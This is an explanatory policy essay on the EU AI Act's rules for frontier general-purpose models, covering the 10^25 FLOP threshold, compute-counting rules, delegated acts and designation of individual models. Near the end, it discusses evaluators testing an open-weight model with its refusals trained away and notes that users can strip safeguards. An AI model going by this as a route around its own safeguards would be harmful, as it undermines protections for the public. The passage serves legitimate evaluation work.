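# Where safety advocates can still shape the EU AI Act's rules for frontier AI models

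## What the Act fixes for frontier models and what it leaves open

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts most uses of AI by how much harm they could do. The overview *AI Act* from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, lists nine practices the law bans, including social scoring, and a set of high-risk uses it allows under conditions, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, passed the Act.

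Chapter V, a separate and much shorter part of the law, covers the general-purpose AI models underneath such products. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a model becomes an AI system only once a developer adds further components, such as a user interface. A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The provider is the company or body that develops the model and places it on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time. Most of the duties in Chapter V depend on that placement.

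"Frontier model" is the field's name for the most capable models at a given time. The Act instead uses the term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model for short. It places its heaviest duties on the providers of these models.

Chapter V interests AI safety advocates (researchers, non-profits and campaigners who want to lower the chance that frontier models cause large-scale harm) partly because the duties it sets are vague. Legislators left much of the duties' scope and meaning to later decisions, many of which have not been made yet.

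### What every provider owes

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose AI models. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers. The provider must also give firms that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Finally, it must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

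Providers are exempt from the first two of these duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), along with information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models.

Article 53 does not limit a model's capabilities or require anyone to make the model safer. Outsiders also see little of what providers produce under the article. The training summary is public, but confidentiality rules protect the documentation the Commission obtains.

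### What providers of systemic-risk models owe on top

The safety duties are in Article 55. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, maintains an annotated copy of the Act, and its page *Article 55* reproduces the legal definition of systemic risk beside the duties. A systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model.

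The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk category. It may have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computation). Or the Commission may designate it after deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. A provider whose model meets the first condition has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

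Once a model is in the category, its provider must also:

1. evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
2. assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
3. track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
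4. ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

That is nearly all Article 55 says about safety. It doesn't list dangerous capabilities to test for, set a level of remaining risk at which a provider must hold a model back, or give a measure of "adequate". One company might spend a week testing whether its model helps with biological weapons and another six months, and both could argue from the wording alone that they had complied. The second duty is also unclear because it mentions risks from development, while the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development before they reach the market.

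Until a harmonised standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with their duties. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities take it to comply with the duties the standard covers. A provider that uses neither the code nor a standard must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Because a standard is meant to replace the code, work on the code may lose much of its value if the standard is weaker.

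### When the duties apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Providers have had to meet the duties in Chapter V since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no means under the Act to punish a breach. According to the calendar in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, neither the article on fines nor the chapter with the Commission's investigative powers took effect early, so both applied from the general date of 2 August 2026. Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) that the rules on models became enforceable that day.

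Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. As of December 2026, enforcement began four months ago and the grace period for these older models has eight months left.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 (text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It left the core duties on frontier models in place. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every addition and deletion, shows none in Articles 51 to 55.

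### The instruments that can still change them

The Commission cannot change the four safety duties in Article 55 by itself. It can amend some other parts of the Act through delegated acts, which are binding rules that take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects in time. For general-purpose models, those parts are the thresholds for the systemic-risk category, the criteria for designation, the methods for measuring some of what providers document, and the lists of what the documentation must contain. Adding a fifth safety duty, such as a duty to obtain outside approval before release, would take new legislation.

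The Commission and several other bodies can still do much to determine who bears the four duties and what those duties mean in practice.

| Instrument | Who decides | How binding it is | Where an outsider can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | The Commission; Parliament or the Council can block it within three months, or six if either extends the period | Binding on all providers it covers | Evidence and comments to the Commission before adoption; afterwards, appeals to members of Parliament and governments |
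| Designation decision | The Commission, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert | Binding on the provider of one model, which can request reassessment after six months | Evidence about that model, sent to the AI Office or the scientific panel |
| Qualified alert | The scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office | Not binding; it allows the Commission to open an assessment | Evidence to the panel's members; applications for seats on it |
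| Code of practice | The AI Office organises the drafting; the Commission assesses whether the result is adequate | Voluntary; providers can use it to demonstrate compliance | Contributions to drafting and to later revisions |
| Guidelines | The Commission | Not binding on courts, but they steer the Commission's own enforcement | Replies to consultations; legal and technical submissions |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies write it; the Commission requests it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity for those who follow it | Technical committees, usually through a national standards body |
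| Legislative amendment | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Fully binding; it can change any part of the Act | Consultations before the proposal; members of Parliament and governments during negotiation |

Parliament and the Council can veto a delegated act but cannot edit it, so whoever influences the Commission's draft influences the final text. The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke it at any time. A legislative amendment is slower and needs both institutions to agree on the wording. The adopted text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council decided on 29 June.

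Guidelines are formally the weakest entry, but they interpret the terms that the Act's duties depend on, such as "provider" and "placing on the market". The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes guidelines that clarify which actions count as placing a model on the market. They also keep a company that fine-tunes another firm's model from automatically taking on all of a provider's duties. A provider that disagrees with the guidelines can go to court, but until a court rules, it faces a supervisor that has already published its interpretation.

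The code's legal standing is odder, and the Omnibus made it more so. Before July 2026, the Commission could give a code "general validity" across the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding rule that it adopts after a vote by a committee of member states. Parliament and the Council deleted that power. They reasoned, in recital 41 of the Future of Life Institute's copy, that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. But Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved code of practice". The recital could resolve this mismatch, since it would let providers rely on any code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but a recital explains a law and does not itself create duties.

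If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may adopt common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55, again by implementing act. These rules would bind every provider, whether or not it had signed the code. This possibility gives the voluntary code more weight, at least if providers believe the Commission would adopt such rules.

Advocates have few formal rights here. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's redline, the AI Office may invite providers to help draw up a code, while civil society organisations "may support the process". Companies that build on a model have an explicit right to complain to the AI Office about its provider, but the same provision doesn't extend that right to advocacy groups. Advocates therefore mostly have to supply evidence, arguments or draft wording that decision-makers find useful. This is a real form of influence in a technical field with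 a small regulator, but it depends on someone involved in the decision wanting the help.

### A yardstick for comparing venues

An advocate with a limited budget cannot work on all seven instruments, and influence per unit of effort is a better guide to choosing among them than how binding each one is. This measure is the chance that the advocate's work changes a decision, multiplied by the change's effect on risk and by how long the change lasts, then divided by the effort required.

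Influence per unit of effort = (chance × effect × duration) ÷ cost

The chance has to be the chance that advocacy changes the outcome. If the Commission would have tightened a rule anyway, an advocate who asked for it made no difference. Preventing a rule from being weakened counts as much as strengthening one. Advocacy can also do harm, for example when a campaign to reopen a law gives the law's opponents the opportunity they needed to weaken it.

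In this invented example, one point is a small, fixed reduction in the yearly risk of serious harm from frontier models. One advocate spends a year trying to get a clearer incident-reporting measure into the code of practice. The attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, and the measure would be worth 2 points a year for three years, until a standard replaced it. The score is 0.20 × 2 × 3 ÷ 1 = 1.2. A team spends five person-years seeking an amendment that would impose strict safety duties before release. The amendment would be worth 40 points a year for ten years, but the team's work has a 1 per cent chance of bringing it about. The score is 0.01 × 40 × 10 ÷ 5 = 0.8.

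The amendment, if it passed, would do almost 70 times as much good as the better reporting measure (400 points against 6). But the reporting measure is expected to do more good for its cost, because it is 20 times as likely to succeed and costs a fifth as much.

The margin is small, however. If the amendment's chance were 2 per cent instead of 1, its score would double to 1.6 and the ranking would reverse, and nobody can reliably tell a 1 per cent political chance from a 2 per cent one. All the figures are judgements, and experts' estimates of effect differ by far more than a factor of two. The yardstick is most useful for locating disagreements. Two advocates who rank the venues differently can compare their four terms to see whether they disagree about politics, the danger, how long rules last or the cost.

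## Changing the compute threshold

The compute threshold, 10^25 FLOP, brings models into the systemic-risk category without the Commission having to examine them first. The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the Act, and some governments want it raised. The Commission also decides, in guidelines, which computation providers must count, and changing those rules can move a model above or below the threshold even if the threshold stays the same.

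### What the presumption does

A model belongs in the category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat this as a moving standard. A model that was among the most advanced in 2023 may not be in 2026.

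Capabilities are hard to measure and can't be tested before a model exists, so the Act uses training computation as a stand-in. The European Commission explained this choice in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), estimating that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and noting that only a handful of companies were developing systemic-risk models.

The compute threshold determines who bears the burden of proof. A provider whose model exceeds it has to show that the model is an exception. A model below the threshold that matches the most advanced ones still legally belongs in the category, but its provider has no duty to notify the Commission. The Commission would have to notice the model and make the case itself, for example by designating it.

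Article 51(3) provides that the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. This creates a duty, but the Commission judges when it arises and has no deadline. The article gives two examples of developments that could justify a change. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes computation cheaper, so more companies cross the threshold with models that are far from the frontier, which is a reason to raise it.

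### How a delegated act would change the number

The procedure has five steps.

1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts whom each member state designates, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* sets out. These experts advise but do not vote.
2. The Commission normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public feedback. Anyone can reply, including advocacy groups.
3. The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
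4. The objection period of three to six months begins. Under *Article 97*, it ends early if both Parliament and the Council tell the Commission that they will not object.
5. If neither objects, the act enters into force.

An objection is hard to organise because it needs either a majority of all members of Parliament, so every absence helps the Commission, or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. Two governments that dislike a draft can't block it alone. They, like advocates, have their best opportunity in the first two steps.

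Even an uncontested change would take several months. If the Commission published a draft in January 2027 and adopted it in March, the new threshold would normally apply from June at the earliest, or from September if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. The new threshold would also be fairly durable, because revoking the Commission's power does not affect delegated acts already in force. *Article 97* (activeMind.legal) requires the Commission to report on its use of the power nine months before the current five-year term ends, around the start of November 2028.

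### Estimating a model's training computation

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, recommend a simple rule of thumb for most cases:

Training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, with about two to process the token and about four to work out how the parameter should change. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula counts only the parameters in use.

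Few developers publish both numbers, so the clearest examples date from 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate is almost four times the threshold. Erben and colleagues compared it with a more detailed calculation that includes the extra compute needed to process long texts. That calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, about 6 per cent more.

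DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was a strong model for its time and falls below the line. According to the company's technical report, it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is a third of the threshold. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3 and its successor R1 as examples of a wider trend of models needing less and less computation to reach a given level of capability.

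A provider can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieved in practice. The Commission's guidelines give an example using Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation. On those figures, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. Reaching 10^26 in the same time would take 100,000 chips.

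The guidelines let a provider use either method, as long as it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. A model reported at 7.7 × 10^24 could therefore be at the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring providers to report both estimates so that the regulator can spot inconsistent figures. The Commission did not include this in the guidelines, but it could add it without changing the Act.

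### What providers have to count

The formula works for a single stage of training, but modern models go through several. Under recital 111 of the Act, the total covers whatever a provider does before deployment to make the model more capable, which includes fine-tuning and producing synthetic data as well as pre-training. The guidelines turn this into a general rule, with listed exceptions, that providers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities.

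| Computation spent on | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other step that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Yes, including samples that the provider discards |
| Training existing models whose weights the provider merges into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
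| Training a larger "parent" model from which the new model learns (distillation) | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers during training | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming that do not improve the model | No |
| Research experiments that improve a model only through what staff learn from them | No |

The list does not mention reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The compute used to update the model's parameters counts under the general rule. The compute used to generate the attempts probably counts too, by analogy with discarded synthetic samples, but a provider could argue otherwise. This uncertainty matters more as developers move towards methods in which models generate much of their own training material, a shift Erben and colleagues describe as already under way in 2025.

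The exception for distillation could matter even more. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and never sells it, but uses it to teach a smaller one. Training the smaller model takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and private data for it takes another 1 × 10^24. The smaller model's official total is 7 × 10^24, below the threshold, though much of its ability comes from the larger one. If the Commission deleted the exception, the total would rise to 2.07 × 10^26, far above the threshold.

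Under the guidelines' wording, a developer could also take a model out of the presumption by publishing its synthetic data. Suppose the developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Publishing the data would remove the second figure from the count, leaving the model below the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues warned that any fixed definition of cumulative computation gives developers a reason to use training methods that meet its wording but avoid its purpose.

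The Commission can amend the guidelines without giving Parliament or the Council a chance to object. It has already changed a related threshold this way. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the draft guidelines proposed classifying models as general-purpose above 10^22 FLOP, while the final version, published less than two months after the public consultation closed, used 10^23. The Commission explained in a footnote that several of its original reference models were academic or non-profit research projects and did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover.

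The Commission chose that number itself, but 10^25 is in the Act, and guidelines cannot overrule the law. Guidelines that left out synthetic data would also contradict the recital, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject them. But the recital does not mention distillation or helper models, so the Commission has more discretion over those. It has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology requires, and it invites civil society organisations to respond to future consultations. For an advocate with technical staff, a well-argued submission on distillation may be the easiest way to affect which models the threshold covers.

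### The case for raising the threshold

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex.

Their best argument is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Evaluations, incident reporting and security cost roughly the same for a model two years behind as for the best in the world. If that work cost €5 million per model (an invented figure), it would add 10 per cent to the cost of a €50 million training run and 1 per cent to that of a €500 million one. A European company trying to catch up would carry a heavier burden relative to its size, even though its model would add little risk because stronger ones are already on sale.

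Erben and colleagues also recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, but for different reasons. They argued that 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They thought a compute threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for a regulator with limited staff to examine properly. Because training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, they expected the threshold to need regular increases and suggested reviewing it twice a year. Outside experts wrote the study, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

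Twice-yearly reviews would fit badly with the delegated-act procedure, in which the objection period alone lasts three to six months. Writing a formula into the act could avoid this problem. Erben and colleagues discuss setting the threshold at one-tenth of the largest known training run, so a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would give a threshold of 5 × 10^25. But they point out that leading companies could then influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. A company that announced a huge training run would raise the threshold and release competitors' models below it from the presumption.

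The case for raising the threshold also relies on the Commission's power to designate a dangerous model that falls below it. Erben and colleagues argue that, because of this power, the threshold need not be perfect. The argument is sound if the Commission is ready to designate models, but there is some evidence that it isn't. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, February 2026) described an internal document in which the Commission had "de-prioritized" work on the criteria for designation.

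### Updating it and making exceptions easier

Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported pairing a revised threshold with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption, according to Bertuzzi's July 2025 report. This combination would let a company use evidence to remove a large but unremarkable model from the category, without the Commission having to release every model of similar size.

The Act already contains a mechanism of this kind, since a provider can attach arguments to its notification. It has to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. Under the guidelines, the provider should supply benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished, and is strongly advised to add details such as the model's size, architecture and training methods. Promising good safeguards does not help, because the Commission believes a model with safeguards still poses the risks that the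 safeguards address. The provider must carry out all the duties while the Commission considers the request. If the Commission agrees, the provider is free of them immediately, but it must notify again if the facts change substantially.

A small company may find seeking an exception unattractive because it has to do the work first and argue afterwards, against a standard that the guidelines do not express as a score or a rank. The Commission could improve the mechanism by revising the guidelines to state which benchmark results would normally justify an exception, or to set a deadline for its answer. Suspending the duties while it decides would be a larger step and would probably take new legislation, since Article 51(3) covers thresholds, benchmarks and indicators but not the procedure for exceptions.

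This is the most promising concession safety advocates can offer governments that worry about local firms, because it covers only the models those governments have in mind. A higher threshold would also exempt any models from the largest American and Chinese developers that fall between the old threshold and the new one.

### Keeping it at 10^25

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for relying on training compute because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can estimate it early, and outsiders can check it. They consider it much better than other proposed metrics as an initial filter, though an imperfect proxy for risk. Heim also co-wrote the later Joint Research Centre study with the same main title, which recommended 10^26, so support for compute thresholds does not imply support for the Act's current one.

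The argument for leaving the threshold alone is that a filter for further scrutiny should err on the side of being too low. If it is too low, a company with a harmless model does some unnecessary safety work and can ask for an exception, whereas a threshold that is too high lets a company with a dangerous model avoid even telling the Commission that the model exists.

Algorithmic progress strengthens this argument. As developers get more capability from each unit of computation, models just above and just below a fixed threshold become more capable. People who care about absolute danger, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, should want the threshold to fall over time, while those who want the regulator to concentrate on the newest and least understood models should want it to rise with the frontier. Erben and colleagues identify this choice of goal as an open question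 for policymakers, and much of the disagreement about the threshold follows from it. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours the second goal because it compares models with the most advanced ones. Its definition of systemic risk gives some support to the first because it refers to harm to public health and safety.

A low threshold still has a drawback. The Act describes exceptions as exceptional, and if most models above the threshold eventually qualified for one, the presumption would lose credibility and the AI Office would spend its time processing requests. How soon that could happen depends on how many models are above the threshold.

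### Testing capabilities instead

A third group of critics objects to the metric itself. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, argues that one-dimensional compute thresholds depart significantly from the Act's original technology-neutral approach. A threshold based on operations favours training methods that use fewer of them, regardless of what the resulting models can do.

A compute threshold takes no account of how well a developer used its computation, as DeepSeek-V3 shows. Measuring capabilities directly would address this, and the Joint Research Centre has commissioned work on how to do it. The European Commission (2025) lists six external studies in the same collection, including a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities and a study of safety benchmarks. Another, described in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, suggests using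 the number of people who use a model as an indicator. Reach would help with risks that grow with the size of the audience, such as the spread of false information. It would do little to identify a model that is dangerous even if only ten people use it, and nobody knows a model's reach until after its release.

Another problem with capability tests is that a developer can only forecast the results before training starts, whereas it already knows its computing budget. Tests also go out of date as models improve, and a company that knows which score triggers the duties has a reason to stay just under it. These problems make tests a poor replacement for the compute threshold, but they are less serious if tests supplement it. Article 51(3) expressly allows the Commission to add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act. The guidelines imply that such an act could create a new trigger for notification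 alongside the 10^25 threshold.

One delegated act could therefore offer a compromise acceptable to both sides. It could raise the compute threshold to 10^26 and extend the presumption to any model between 10^25 and 10^26 that scores close to the leading models on a set of published tests. This would exempt a European developer with a large but weaker model while still covering a highly capable model trained efficiently. It would be difficult to choose tests that companies cannot easily game, and to keep them current through a procedure that takes months.

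### What a rise to 10^26 would release

The strength of the workload argument depends on how many models have passed 10^25, and nobody has counted them very precisely. In 2025 Erben and colleagues forecast the number for three dates up to August 2026. Their forecasts across the three dates ranged from 25 to 2,007, and they mention "hundreds" as an aggressive projection for 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported that the research organisation Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by 7 May 2026. This figure is second-hand, and the same site had given 12 a month earlier, so it indicates the order of magnitude at most.

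If the count is roughly right, it was near the bottom of the forecast. Thirty models are more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues thought ideal, but not an overwhelming number, and some of them may not be on the EU market. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. Still, a regulator with 60 models to watch could give the weakest ones little attention without releasing their providers from their duties.

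More importantly, a higher threshold could remove the presumption from some highly capable models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the company's 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Claude models are among the most capable on the market. If his statement holds under the Commission's counting rules, a threshold of 10^26 would remove the presumption from most of Anthropic's current models.

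This is a serious problem for raising the threshold in step with the trend. Had the threshold grown four- to five-fold a year since legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023, it would now be between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27. Most of the 2026 Claude models would fall short of even the lower figure by a factor of six or more. Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers began to gain capability mainly through low-compute improvements to existing models, but found no sign of this in 2025. McCandlish's statement shows that a developer can now build highly capable models well below the threshold that looked suitable for the frontier a year earlier. It does not show that the capability came mainly from low-compute improvements to existing models, since efficient pre-training or distillation could produce the same result.

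There are two reasons for caution. "Most" allows for exceptions, and if those are Anthropic's strongest models, a threshold of 10^26 would still cover the models that matter most. A company's own figure may also leave out computation that the Commission counts, such as that used to generate private synthetic data. The AI Office could settle both points by asking, because providers above the current threshold must already report their training computation to two significant figures. The public cannot see those reports.

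Raising the threshold would end the duty to notify the Commission for models that fell below the new level. Their providers would no longer have the four safety duties in Article 55, unless the Commission showed that the models had high-impact capabilities or designated them as posing systemic risk. Providers of open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 405B would also regain the exemption from most documentation duties if their models left the systemic-risk category and their licences qualified as free and open-source. Companies might continue their safety testing voluntarily, but the Commission could no longer fine them for stopping.

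### Where the matter stands

In July 2025 the Commission seemed close to updating the threshold. Bertuzzi reported that it would tell member states about its plan at a meeting on 18 September, and that it preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules. That simplification became the Digital Omnibus, which left the threshold unchanged. In February 2026 the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's 2026 priorities. By April, according to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission still had not committed to one.

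On 23 November 2026, the European Commission's online text of Article 51 still gave the threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations. Because of the objection period, a delegated act adopted in December would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

Delay benefits advocates who want to keep the current threshold and has no downside for them, but a campaign against a higher threshold could spend a year opposing a proposal that never comes. It would take less effort to prepare the evidence now and use it if a draft appears. The most useful evidence would be a list of models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP with their results on tests of dangerous capabilities, because it would show the Commission and national experts what they would be exempting. The same list would support a submission on the counting rules. It would also interest the scientific panel, which, according to the European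 Commission, has expertise in measuring compute and advises on how to classify models.

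## Designating individual models

The Commission can designate an individual model as a systemic-risk model, so advocates worried about a specific model can make a case about that model rather than the whole industry. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the power exists for models that may pose systemic risks without reaching the compute threshold. Neither Parliament nor the Council can veto a designation, and it takes effect as soon as the Commission informs the provider.

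Capable models trained with less compute were already a concern in 2025. A comment published by the law firm Pinsent Masons that year said DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities were possible with less compute, and that the AI Office could designate models based on their capabilities. This power would matter much more if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. If 20 capable models fell between the old and new thresholds, the Commission might need 20 separate, reasoned decisions to keep them all in the systemic-risk category.

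### The procedure in Article 52

The provider normally starts the procedure. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must notify within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will meet it. In its guidelines, the Commission expects companies to estimate their total training computation before the main pre-training run, because they have to reserve the computing power in advance. A company that plans in January to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP by May should notify in January. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold should keep checking throughout the model's life, since later training can push the total over.

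If the provider uses its notification to argue for an exception, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file before rejecting the argument. Even if the provider wins the argument, the Commission can still designate the same model later.

If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. The safety duties apply from the day the model met the condition. If a model crossed the threshold on 1 March and the Commission designates it on 1 September, the provider has owed those duties for six months.

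The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it judges to match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. This is the usual route for models below the compute threshold. The duties start when the provider learns of the decision, so the Commission cannot punish the provider for doing no safety testing before then.

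A provider can ask for reassessment six months after this second kind of designation, and again six months after any refusal. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. Advances in other models may count as a new reason, because the standard rises as the most advanced models improve.

The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list includes both the models that providers notified the Commission about and those that the Commission designated itself.

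### The criteria in Annex XIII

When it designates a model for equivalent capabilities or impact, the Commission has to consider seven criteria. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, a law firm's copy of the annex, reproduces them. In plain words, they are:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used for training, or stand-ins such as its cost, duration or energy use;
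- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other capability evaluations, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomously it works and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access;
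- the number of registered end users.

Designation does not require a minimum score. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, and the legal test is equivalent capabilities "or" impact, so a model could qualify on either. The presumption about business users applies only to reach. A model that 10,000 European firms use is not automatically a systemic-risk model, although its provider would struggle to argue that few people depend on it. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) studied reach for the Joint Research Centre in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*.

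For a model that is dangerous but not widely used, the evaluation results matter most. The European Commission states in an FAQ that the autonomy or tool use of the models behind AI agents "can be decisive" in a designation.

The Commission can amend the annex by delegated act to specify and update the criteria, under the same procedure as for the compute threshold. It could name particular tests of cyber or biological capability, or explain how to measure the reach of a model that people download without registering. The wording probably does not let it add an unrelated criterion. The Commission has no duty to act when technology changes, as it does with the threshold, and it had given the work low priority by February 2026. More precise criteria would make a designation easier to defend in court, but developers would also know what to avoid.

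### A capable model below the threshold

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model with 300 billion parameters, of which 30 billion are active for each token, and trains it on 20 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and heavy post-training, including private synthetic data, adds 2.4 × 10^24. The total of 6 × 10^24 is 40 per cent below the threshold. Part of the model's skill comes from a much larger parent model, whose training computation does not count towards the total. In tests, the new model finds and exploits software flaws almost as well as the best commercial models.

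Several of the criteria do little to support designation. The model's training computation is below the threshold, it handles only text and code, and people who download the weights do not register, so the company may have few registered users of either kind. The model was trained on more data than Llama 3.1 405B, which helps slightly. The case therefore depends on the fifth criterion: the model's test results, its ability to carry out a long attack without help, and its use of tools such as a command line.

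An outside evaluator can gather much of this evidence without the company's permission, because the weights are public. The most useful evidence would be a comparison with the leading models, using the same tools, time limits and unpublished tasks, because the legal standard is a comparison. The evaluator should also test a version with its refusals trained away, because anyone who downloads the model can train them away. With the evaluator's logs and code, the AI Office could repeat the work.

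Testing models on more tasks makes the comparison between them more precise. If a leading model solves 62 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 57, the gap is 5 points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 14 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples. The true gap could be as large as 19 points, or the new model could be better. With 400 tasks and the same success rates, the margin would fall to about 7 points. An evaluator who has time for only one improvement should probably add tasks.

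The company could respond that the evaluator's software, rather than the model, produced most of the result, but the annex expressly counts the tools a model can use. It could also point to its safeguards, but the Commission has already rejected that argument from providers contesting the compute presumption, and users can remove safeguards from open weights.

The provider's best answer is that the model excels in one field but is mediocre in the rest, so its capabilities are not equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission could reply that the Act does not require a model to match the leaders at everything, and that systemic risk includes harm to public security. Both readings are plausible. An evaluator can strengthen the Commission's position by also testing general reasoning and programming, provided the model does well.

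If the Commission designated the model, the company would have to meet the four safety duties in Article 55 and would lose the open-source exemption from most documentation duties. The Commission could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded, so designating an open-weight model after release helps mainly by governing what the company does next. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so the designation should cover the provider's later versions built on that run. A successor with a new pre-training run would need a new decision.

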